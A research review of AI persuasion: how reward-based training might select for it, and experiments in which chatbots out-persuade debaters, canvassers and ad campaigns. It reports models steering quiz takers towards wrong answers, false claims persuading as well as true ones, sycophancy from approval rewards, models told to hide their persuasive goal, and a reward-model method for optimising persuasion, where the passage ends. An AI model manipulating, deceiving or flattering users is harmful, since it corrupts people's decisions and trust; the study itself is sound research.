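# Persuasion in AI systems and whether training selects for it

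## What persuasion means here, and how training could select for it

AI persuasion occurs when an AI system changes what people believe, prefer or do by communicating with them. These systems are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them, and hundreds of millions of people use these chatbots every week. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest current models change minds in text conversation more than expert human persuaders do.

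Why models can persuade people is less clear. A developer might train a model to persuade. Training that rewards answers people approve of might make a model persuasive unintentionally. Or the skill might come with wide knowledge and fluent argument, as it often does in people. A developer who wants a less persuasive or more honest model has to know which of these is true before deciding what to change.

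### Persuasion, manipulation, sycophancy and deception

Suppose a financial adviser wants a client to put her savings into a fund she already half likes. He can give her sound reasons, such as the fund's low fees and its shares in hundreds of companies. He can flatter her by calling her instinct about the fund excellent when he thinks it poor. He can avoid mentioning the 5% charge for taking the money out early. Or he can lie and tell her that no such charge exists. She may well buy the fund in all four cases, and someone who sees only the purchase cannot tell which method he used.

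Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them, fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. The adviser's lie is manipulation, specifically deception, which means causing someone to hold a false belief. His flattery is sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate.

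The adviser's silence about the charge is harder to judge, because everyone who argues for something selects facts. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, use selective facts as their example of persuasion that may be hard to classify. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, ask whether a message exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage the listener's decision-making. By that test, the adviser manipulates his client if the charge would have changed her mind and he is counting on her not to ask. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues also acknowledge that real persuaders mix their methods. A fitness coach, for example, may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session.

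Some authors use the word "persuasion" only for the rational kind. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that philosophers disagree over whether deception is a kind of manipulation or manipulation a kind of deception. The broad sense of persuasion suits questions about training, because a reward for the client's purchase would be the same whether sound reasons or a lie led to it.

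*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) reports that most definitions of deception require a deceiver who intends to instil a belief he thinks is false, but whether language models have beliefs or intentions is disputed. Jones and Bergen drop this requirement and define deception by its effect on the listener. Because their definition also covers innocent errors, they reserve "strategic deception" for false output that depends on rewards or instructions. Persuasion without intent does seem to happen. *Artificial Influence* (2023) describes the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient, although Google had no wish to convince him of this.

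Sycophancy is the reverse of most persuasion, because the model moves towards the position the user already holds. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with the popular definition of sycophancy as a model's tendency to match the user's beliefs in preference to the truth. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreement from praise, and counts agreement as sycophantic only where the model answers a neutral version of the question correctly, since otherwise it may just lack the relevant knowledge. *BASIL* (2025) adds that a user who objects may have supplied real evidence, in which case good reasoning would lead the model to change its answer.

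Compellingness is how convincing an answer seems to its reader, whether or not it is true. An answer can be compelling without any agenda behind it. For example, a wrong solution to a physics problem, laid out confidently in numbered steps, persuades its reader only that the solution is right. This kind of persuasion may matter most for training.

### What a model can do, and to whom

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate a model's capability, or what it can do when asked, from its propensity, or what it tends to do unasked. The study tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with the model, which had a hidden instruction to push one option. In one condition, the researchers also told it to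 use manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation.

An AI grader, meaning a language model that scores another model's answers, then searched the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative cue. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for them and in 8.8% when they did not. In these conversations, both versions of the model moved people more than the control material did on three of four outcomes, but the two versions did not differ significantly. In the investment task, however, the openly manipulative version strengthened the existing leanings of more people. The number of manipulative cues is therefore a poor guide to how many people change their minds.

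The 8.8% is also an odd sort of propensity, since the model was still instructed to persuade. It measures how often a model with that instruction becomes manipulative. This design does not measure how often a model tries to persuade without being told to.

The target of the persuasion also matters. A charity that asks a model for a fundraising letter wants donors persuaded, and the charity's staff are the model's users, not its targets. A person who asks the same model whether to give to that charity presumably wants honest advice. In its published rules, called the Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to avoid steering users with an agenda, and a model could write excellent fundraising letters without breaking that rule. But persuading donors and steering users take much the same skill. Laboratory studies fall between the two cases, because researchers write the instruction to persuade and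 the person chatting with the model is a participant who has not seen it. These studies are good evidence of capability, but they give much less information about whether a model steers its own users when nobody has told it to.

### How researchers measure persuasive impact

Researchers usually measure persuasion with a randomized experiment. Say 1,000 people rate their agreement with a heavier tax on sugary drinks from 0 to 100, and the average is 45. Researchers randomly assign each person to chat either with a persuader who argues for the tax or about something neutral, such as holidays. Everyone then rates the tax again, and the average is 57 in the persuaded group and 47 in the neutral group. The persuasive impact is the difference between those later averages, 10 points. Comparing the two groups excludes the 2-point rise that happened without any argument.

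Hackenburg and colleagues used this design with ten UK policy stances. In the neutral condition, participants chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. A typical persuasive conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes.

An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone shifts a little, or that one person in five shifts by fifty points and the rest don't move. The average also counts a shift produced by a false statistic the same as one produced by a true statistic. The result depends on the comparison, too. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that leaned towards one option, so their study tests what a conversation adds to slanted reading material. Their results can't be compared directly with the percentage points from a neutral-chat study.

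### How developers make a model

Training starts with text prediction. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the program, which guesses what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal connections after wrong guesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this stage takes weeks or months and calls the result a base model.

A base model has learned a lot but answers questions badly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts one with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model adds George W. Bush, then rambles about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the 2009 calendar. A fully trained model answers the same prompt in two sentences.

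Post-training is all the training after text prediction. It usually begins with imitation, in which the developer collects good answers to many questions and trains the model to predict them. The developer then collects preference data by showing raters two or more answers to the same question and recording which they like better. It uses these data to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as the raters would.

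Then, during reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Repeating this over many rounds is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train on the preference data directly. Lambert calls the reward in RLHF "at best a proxy objective". The developer wants good answers, but the score predicts which answers people will like.

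For some tasks, developers can replace the rater with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its unit tests or a sum matches the known answer. A reward based on such a check is called a verifiable reward. Training with verifiable rewards works for mathematics and code, and has taken up a growing share of training effort in the last two years. No such check exists for career advice or an essay on tax policy.

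Real training is messier than this outline. Developers alternate between methods, reuse model-written answers as training examples and revise models in response to user feedback. They also publish little about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how companies develop their most advanced models, so outsiders often have to infer a model's rewards from how it behaves.

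### What "selected for" means

Training selects for a behaviour when rewarding it makes it more frequent, even if nobody intends or notices this. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and later models used it even more. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to answers to the same problem without those words.

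The habit then spread. Nerdy conversations made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, mentions of creatures also increased in answers written without the Nerdy instruction, at nearly the same relative rate as in answers written with it. OpenAI thinks that the behaviour carried over to these other answers, and that model-written answers with many such mentions then went back into the training data and reinforced it. OpenAI is interpreting its own records, and the evidence for the spread is a correlation, though a fairly convincing one.

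Persuasion could spread through a model by the same route, and it would be much harder to detect. OpenAI could search for the word "goblin", but no single word marks an answer as persuasive, and measuring persuasive impact takes hundreds of human participants.

### Three explanations

**Direct selection** is training in which the reward directly measures persuasion, for example by a shift in ratings, a donation or a sale. Jones and Bergen point out that reinforcement learning makes this possible, that click-through rates and similar metrics would provide plenty of feedback, and that a model trained this way might find arguments that work for reasons its operators don't understand. If direct selection explains why current models are persuasive, their training must have included such a reward. Persuasiveness should jump when a developer adds the reward, especially for the audience and outcome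 it measures. If two models have equal general ability but only one was trained with the reward, that one should be more persuasive.

**Indirect selection** is training in which the reward is approval, or some other measure that persuasive answers tend to raise. Sycophancy is a familiar precedent. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) describes the view that it results from RLHF, which optimises for approval and not necessarily for truth. If training selects for persuasion in this way, people's approval of a model's answers should rise faster than the answers' accuracy, with the widest gap on questions that raters cannot easily check. The effect should appear in ordinary answers that nobody asked to be persuasive, and it should shrink when the developer replaces approval with a verifiable reward.

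Persuasiveness may instead be a **by-product of general ability**. The text that models learn from includes many adverts, sermons and closing arguments, and a model that has learned more facts can answer more objections. Jones and Bergen cite work in which a model talked people out of conspiracy theories partly because it was familiar with obscure versions of them. If persuasiveness is a by-product, it should follow general ability regardless of what later training rewards. Even training on mathematics and code should make a model somewhat more persuasive if it makes the model more able overall. Accuracy need not suffer, and the model should be able to persuade on request without any particular tendency to do so otherwise.

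These explanations can all be true, because each may account for different behaviour. General ability could account for most of what a model can do when told to persuade, while rewards for approval could account for what it does when a user just asks a question. Training can only reward, and so select for, behaviour that the model already produces now and then.

Comparisons between released models will not distinguish these explanations very well. Newer models tend to have wider knowledge and more post-training than older ones, so ability, approval and persuasiveness could easily rise together under any of them. The more informative experiments start from one model, change only the reward, and measure both how convinced people are and how often the answers are right.

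## How persuasive current models are when tested against people

Many early comparisons set AI models against ordinary people recruited online, who have little practice at persuasion or reason to try hard. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments to learn how models would do against skilled persuaders who could earn money by winning. The experiments took place between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The researchers preregistered all four, filing their planned analyses before collecting any data.

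### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

In the first three experiments, each participant exchanged typed messages with a human or AI persuader about one of ten UK policy stances. The software paired people as they arrived, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human or AI. The AI persuaders were six models from four developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers instructed all six to persuade by supplying information, the strategy that Hackenburg and other colleagues had found most effective in an earlier study of 19 models.

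The first human persuaders were 132 ordinary workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers then held a tournament in which 1,154 Prolific workers tried to persuade strangers over four rounds and three weeks. They invited roughly the best tenth, 87 people, to compete with the AI. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. For the third experiment, they hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

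The persuaders could win fairly large sums for an online study. The four most persuasive tournament winners won £1,000, £750, £500 and £250, and the top four debaters and top four canvassers won the same amounts. For each conversation, tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so someone half as persuasive as the AI earned £7.50. The debaters had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research, and chose the stances by voting for the ones they expected to argue best.

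The AI still beat every group. The table gives each group's persuasive impact and the AI's lead over it, both in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive impact | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
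| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's impact was about 13 points. Its lead was smallest over the debaters, and even there the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 3.1 to 6.1 points. The canvassers had the highest pay and the most professional experience but scored a little below the debaters, perhaps because fundraising involves less arguing about policy than debating does.

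These averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, four below the AI's. Each person had held only a few conversations, so the statistical model pulled individual estimates towards the group average, which makes exceptional persuaders harder to detect. Without that adjustment, only three of 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance.

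The AI also led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. It did especially well with people who initially opposed the stance. Of these, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In their second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a chance to improve through exposure to the AI, as human board game players have with programs that beat the best of them. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters used a tool that let them chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old transcript. Then they argued the same issues again for the same bonuses.

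The debaters did change how they argued. Their messages grew by 19%, and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasive impact rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Measured against the AI's score in the same experiment, they had trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching and trailed by 4.1 points after it. (The 4.6 points in the table compares them with the AI's average over three experiments.)

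The researchers also tested the AI with limits on its speed and length. In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took under a second. In the second experiment, one version of the AI had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write roughly as much as a debater. Some models kept writing more than the target length and others less, so the researchers adjusted the target every day until the average reply was the right length.

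This slowed AI had no lead over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Its conversations had about as many exchanges as those of the unrestricted AI, so people leaving early can't explain the drop in persuasiveness.

The handicap made the AI both briefer and slower, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered more. The AI's lead is still real, because people typing by hand cannot write 294 words in a second, and a campaign that used a model would have little reason to slow it down. The exception is perhaps a campaign that wanted the model to pass for a person, since participants rated the slowed AI as more human-like.

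### The number of claims, true or false

Longer replies could persuade because they contain more information, or because they make the writer seem more attentive. Participants' ratings of their partners suggest that information is the reason. When the researchers slowed the AI, its ratings for strength of argument and for how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while its ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only about half as much.

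The researchers then measured claim density with an automated system that identified each fact-checkable claim and checked it through web searches. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive impact. After adjusting for claim density, they found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders.

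This is still a correlation between 13 averages, since nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. It also doesn't explain why the slowed AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, even though it made more than twice as many claims. The debaters' 54% increase came to about 1.6 extra claims, which puts them at four or five per conversation. Either each of their claims was more persuasive, or something else in their conversations compensated for making fewer.

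It is also unclear why extra claims would help. Each one might make the case slightly more persuasive. A longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person cares about. Or people might take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, without weighing any of them.

Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasive impact, and the number of accurate claims predicted impact less well than the total number of claims. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

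That last finding implies that a developer who rewarded a model for convincing people, or for leaving them feeling well informed, would reward its false claims about as much as its true ones. But models don't have to rely on false claims. Some in this study were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

### Donations, and what was left months later

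In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after their conversation, so being persuaded could cost them money, unlike agreeing with a policy in a survey. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve.

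People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 percentage points more of their bonus (about 7p) than people who had chatted about something non-political. Those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 points more (about 21p) than the non-political group. More people donated after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and the donors in the AI group also gave larger amounts.

Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, from stirring emotion to explaining what a donation achieves. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that someone who has just been convinced may well rate everything highly, so these ratings are weak evidence of what made people donate.

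In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again. From the three attitude experiments, 2,782 people replied, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. Participants from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversations, and the researchers detected no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers on how much they gave.

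The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, and its estimate of 1.9 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3, is not very precise. Still, a small effect that lasts for months is hard to dismiss as politeness towards the researchers. It also counts against the idea that people give in to a flood of text and soon return to their earlier views, because the AI's effect should then have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect, and it didn't.

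Hackenburg and colleagues list several limits of their study. The participants had signed up for paid online studies, and many took part several times. People who would never choose such a conversation may react differently. The conversations were typed, and human persuaders might do better or worse in speech or face to face. A large donation or a vote might be harder to win than a £1 bonus. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages, which may have slowed those who would normally paste in prepared answers. They add that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get outside a paid survey.

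### Steering people towards right and wrong answers

Studies of policy opinions cannot show whether persuasion left people better or worse informed overall, because a policy stance has no correct answer. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used quiz questions instead in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Their 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

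Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for more often than the one a human persuader argued for, both when that answer was correct (88.6% vs. 85.1%) and when it was incorrect (45.7% vs. 35.4%). Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for correct answers and fell to 55.1% when it argued for incorrect ones. Human persuaders changed accuracy less, raising it to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%.

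As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, people who already get 70% of answers right have more room to get worse than to improve, so the larger gap for wrong answers doesn't necessarily mean that Claude is especially good at deception. But Claude could clearly persuade people toward both right and wrong answers, and its safety training did not stop it from misleading people who stood to lose money.

A second experiment used DeepSeek v3, a model from a Chinese developer. DeepSeek did not differ significantly from human persuaders overall or when arguing for correct answers, but it led by 6.5 points when arguing for incorrect ones. This evidence is weaker because the second experiment had no human persuaders of its own, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with the people from the first experiment, on the question types used in both experiments.

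Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each question, and nearly all of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. After that, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6% before. There was no such drop when quiz takers resisted a human persuader in the same way.

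By contrast, participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues seemed to barely notice false claims. The difference is probably that a quiz taker sometimes knows the answer to a trivia question, whereas very few people can check a statistic about UK policy in the middle of a chat. False claims make a persuader less convincing when listeners can spot them, which is not possible for many of the subjects people ask chatbots about.

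Liu and colleagues also looked for features of Claude's writing that might explain its lead. The best candidate was its use of words that express total certainty, such as "completely" and "definitely". But DeepSeek used such words even more often and was less persuasive overall. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the same idea on newer models and found that the models used these words less than people did, and that the AI's lead remained after adjusting for them. A confident style may have helped Claude in Liu and colleagues' task, but it doesn't seem to explain the AI's lead in general.

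### Voters and campaign adverts

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in conversations with voters around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and found that the models shifted voters' preferences. They compared the size of these shifts with the effects of political adverts, the realistic alternative to a chatbot for most campaigns. The advert effects came from earlier experiments with different people and settings, so the study is good evidence that a chatbot can move voters but only indirect evidence that it moves them more than campaign adverts do.

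Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with a campaign advert. In August 2025, they showed some American participants a video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that immigrants living in the country illegally should be able to pay the lower university fees charged to state residents. Others discussed the proposal with one of four models. The video raised the share of people who supported the proposal by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average. For a second issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used the advert's effect from an earlier study. The chatbots again had the larger effect, at 13.6 points compared with 5.9 for the advert.

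These are changes in the share of people who support a policy, so they are not comparable with the shifts in average agreement that Hackenburg and colleagues reported. The chats also differed from the video advert in both length and format. A typical chat had seven exchanges and more than 600 words from the model, all written to the person reading, while a 60-second video is shorter and cannot answer questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model is a better persuader than whoever wrote the advert, though a campaign choosing between the two may not care why the chatbot works better.

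Another experiment, in November 2025, compared the most recent models from four developers on both issues, with each chatbot arguing against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted support by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. These overall estimates are uncertain because effects varied a lot with the issue and the side the chatbot argued for. But a Claude model also came first in the August experiment, and Grok came last or close to last. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a Claude model, Opus 4.6, was consistently the most persuasive of those they tested.

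Chen and colleagues cast some doubt on how important information is to a model's persuasiveness. They gave half of the chatbots the same information-giving instruction that Hackenburg and colleagues used, and the other half a plain instruction to persuade. Averaged over all models, the two instructions worked about equally well. The information instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0.

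An AI grader, GPT-5.2, rated 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Conversations that used more named sources and numbers were no more persuasive. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person sign a petition, were most strongly associated with persuasion. The causation may be reversed, because a model is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already starting to agree.

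The two studies may conflict partly because they measured different things. One used a grader's impression of how prominent the evidence was, and the other counted claims. A model can make many checkable claims without citing a source for any of them. The earlier study of 19 models, which assigned persuasive strategies at random, had also found a link between claim density and impact.

### Why some comparisons find no lead

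*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled the studies that directly compared persuasive messages from models and people, and found practically no difference. It used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of individual scores. The pooled value was 0.02, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If individual ratings typically fell 25 points above or below their average, the models would lead by half a point, and the data would rule out a lead much above two points. Leaving out studies that had not passed peer review did not meaningfully change the result.

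The pooled average of zero can be consistent with the leads of five to eight points in the newest experiments, because it can combine a lead in some conditions with a deficit in others. The meta-analysis includes a caution that particular contexts may differ. It also appeared before Hackenburg and colleagues had finished their experiments.

Length plausibly matters, because a tight word limit should remove most of a model's advantage if that advantage comes from the amount of information it can supply. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested donation appeals of at most 280 characters, laid out like posts on X. In two experiments, each participant saw six posts for different cancer charities, three written by people and three by GPT-4.5, and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

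In the first experiment, where the human writers had academic training in behavioural science, people gave 14.2% of their bonus to the average AI-written post and 12.7% to the average human-written one. In the second, where the writers were ordinary Americans competing for $10 prizes, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. Both differences are statistically significant, but they amount to a fraction of a cent per post. They are also much smaller than the gap between AI and human canvassers in ten-minute conversations about Save the Children, although the charities, people and sums of money also differed. Tailoring a post to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion raised donations only in the second experiment, and about equally for AI and human writers.

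A model can be more persuasive than people even with a single message. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues had 4,955 Americans read single messages written either by GPT-4 or by professional political consultants. GPT-4's messages shifted people's views two to three points more on average. Nearly all of the difference came from messages for right-wing positions, such as opposing vaccine mandates or claiming that American elections are rigged. On the opposite positions, GPT-4 and the consultants did about equally well.

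Chen and colleagues also found that all four of the newest models they tested shifted people more when arguing for the liberal side of an issue. But different people heard the liberal and conservative arguments, so the gap may come from the audience or the two issues chosen rather than from the models.

The result can also depend on the model. In the quiz experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than people overall, but DeepSeek v3 was not. An earlier study that Chen and Kalla worked on, in a similar setting, tested a Claude 3.5 model and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Their newer experiments, with later models, found that AI was clearly more persuasive. Any average over past studies therefore gives a lot of weight to models that developers have since replaced.

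The result depends just as much on who the human opponents are. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, human impact ranged from 4.7 points for random laypeople to 9.7 for coached debaters. A model with an impact of 7 points would have easily beaten the laypeople, roughly tied with the canvassers and lost to the debaters. Paying people does not by itself make them strong opponents. The human persuaders in the quiz study had money at stake but wrote about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70.

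The experiments so far have not tested some of the people who might be most persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues mention experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians. They also note that their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, whereas much persuasion by text message happens between friends or between doctors and patients. A model that outperforms strangers may not outperform someone the listener already knows and trusts.

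## What makes a model more persuasive: size, instructions, personal data and post-training

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Anthropic, April 2024) was an early test of whether more capable models are more persuasive. Researchers had five of the company's Claude models write arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on unsettled topics, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Members of the public wrote arguments for the same claims, with a bonus for the most persuasive writer. Readers rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it and rated it again. Among both the smaller and the larger models, each new generation shifted ratings more than the one before. Arguments by the most capable model, Claude 3 Opus, did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from those written by people.

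That result is now out of date, because in conversation newer models beat expert persuaders as well as ordinary writers. The trend across generations was also hard to explain, because each generation differs from the last in computing power, data and post-training at once. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, separated several of these causes. It studied 19 models, and the team reused its most effective strategy against debaters and canvassers in 2026.

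### How the study separated the causes

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Each participant discussed one of 707 political stances with a model, and the researchers measured persuasive impact against a control group, as they did again in 2026. The reported total of 76,977 participants includes many people who took part more than once, and the number of different people was 42,357.

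For each conversation, the researchers randomly chose the model, its persuasive strategy and whether it received personal data about the participant. In the second and third experiments, they also randomly chose whether the model had extra help from persuasion training. Participants assigned to different strategies therefore talked to similar mixes of models about similar issues, so if one group's views shifted further than another's, the strategy is the likely reason.

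The researchers also compared conversations with single 200-word messages. A message from GPT-4o shifted views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it shifted them by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a message shifted views by 6.9 points and a conversation by 3.6 points more. The Anthropic study used only single messages, so it probably understated how persuasive Anthropic's models could be in conversation.

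### Size

The researchers measured a model's size by the computation used to train it on text. They gave ten Llama and Qwen models, which anyone can download, the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, one with ten times the computation was on average 1.8 points more persuasive.

This result supports the idea that persuasiveness is partly a by-product of general ability. Every model had the same post-training, which had nothing to do with persuasion, but the larger models were more persuasive when told to persuade. Their claims were also more accurate.

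Size made no clear difference among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. The estimated gain from ten times the computation was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had a persuasive impact of 11.8 points, ahead of GPT-4.5 at 10.5 and Grok 3 at 9.1. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4.5 took roughly five times as much computation as GPT-4o, and Grok 3 roughly twelve times, but the companies have not published the real figures.

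Across all the models, the gain was 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computation. Hackenburg and colleagues extend that trend to predict that a model with 100 times the computation of the largest current ones would gain only about 3.2 points. But general ability doesn't depend only on size, because developers also improve it through post-training, for example with verifiable rewards for mathematics and code. Ability could therefore have a larger effect on persuasion than size does.

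### Instructions and the number of claims

The researchers told every model to persuade the participant and not to reveal that goal, then added one of eight strategies. The simplest was just to be as persuasive as possible. Others included sharing stories, appealing to the person's moral values, showing that other people agreed, and listening at length before making a case, a technique campaigners call deep canvassing.

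The most effective strategy was to supply information by leading with evidence, citing particular studies and choosing facts the person was unlikely to know. Models instructed to do this had an impact of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models given the plain instruction. The next best strategy was 1.4 points better than the plain instruction, while moral appeals and deep canvassing were worse.

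These strategies may work better for human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may find a model less empathetic, which would weaken any technique that relies on people feeling understood. Deep canvassing also spends the first few turns on questions, and the average conversation lasted only nine minutes.

Strategies that led models to make more claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with the information strategy and fewer than ten with the others. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive impact across the study's conditions, and for 75% among the companies' own post-trained models.

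The researchers assigned strategies at random, so this is better evidence than a correlation across different persuaders. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, because a model told to cite studies may also sound more authoritative or pick different arguments. The 27% gain also doesn't apply to every model. Chen and colleagues later found that the same instruction made GPT-5 less persuasive.

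### Personal data

A common worry about AI persuasion is microtargeting, in which a campaign uses what it knows about a person to choose the argument most likely to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three versions. The first gave the model the participant's initial rating and their written reasons for it. The second trained models on earlier conversations that included such details along with the person's age, sex, politics and education. The third gave the same details to a reward model that helped choose the replies.

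Personal data added 0.4 points on average to an impact of 8.5, and none of the three methods added more than one point. With so many participants, the interval was narrow, from 0.2 to 0.6, so the effect is probably real but small.

One possible reason is that people reveal a lot about themselves in conversation anyway. Someone who opposes a new tax may say in their first message that they are worried about small shops, and a model with no personal data can then address that worry. The experiments measured how much a file of personal details adds to such a conversation, but not how much it adds to an advert or a letter, where the reader cannot reply.

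### Training a model to persuade

The study also shows what happens when the reward is persuasion itself. Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model in the following way:

1. They took 56,283 persuasive conversations from the first experiment, together with the participants' ratings before and after.
2. They cut each conversation into partial versions, ending after the first turn, the second turn and so on, so that the reward model could learn to judge a conversation that was still under way.
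3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict the persuasive effect by the end. It also had to predict the participant's next message, whether they had marked the latest message as compelling, and how they would rate the conversation. These extra tasks helped to stop it from fitting quirks of the training examples.
4. In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies to every message from a participant. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the reply with the highest score.

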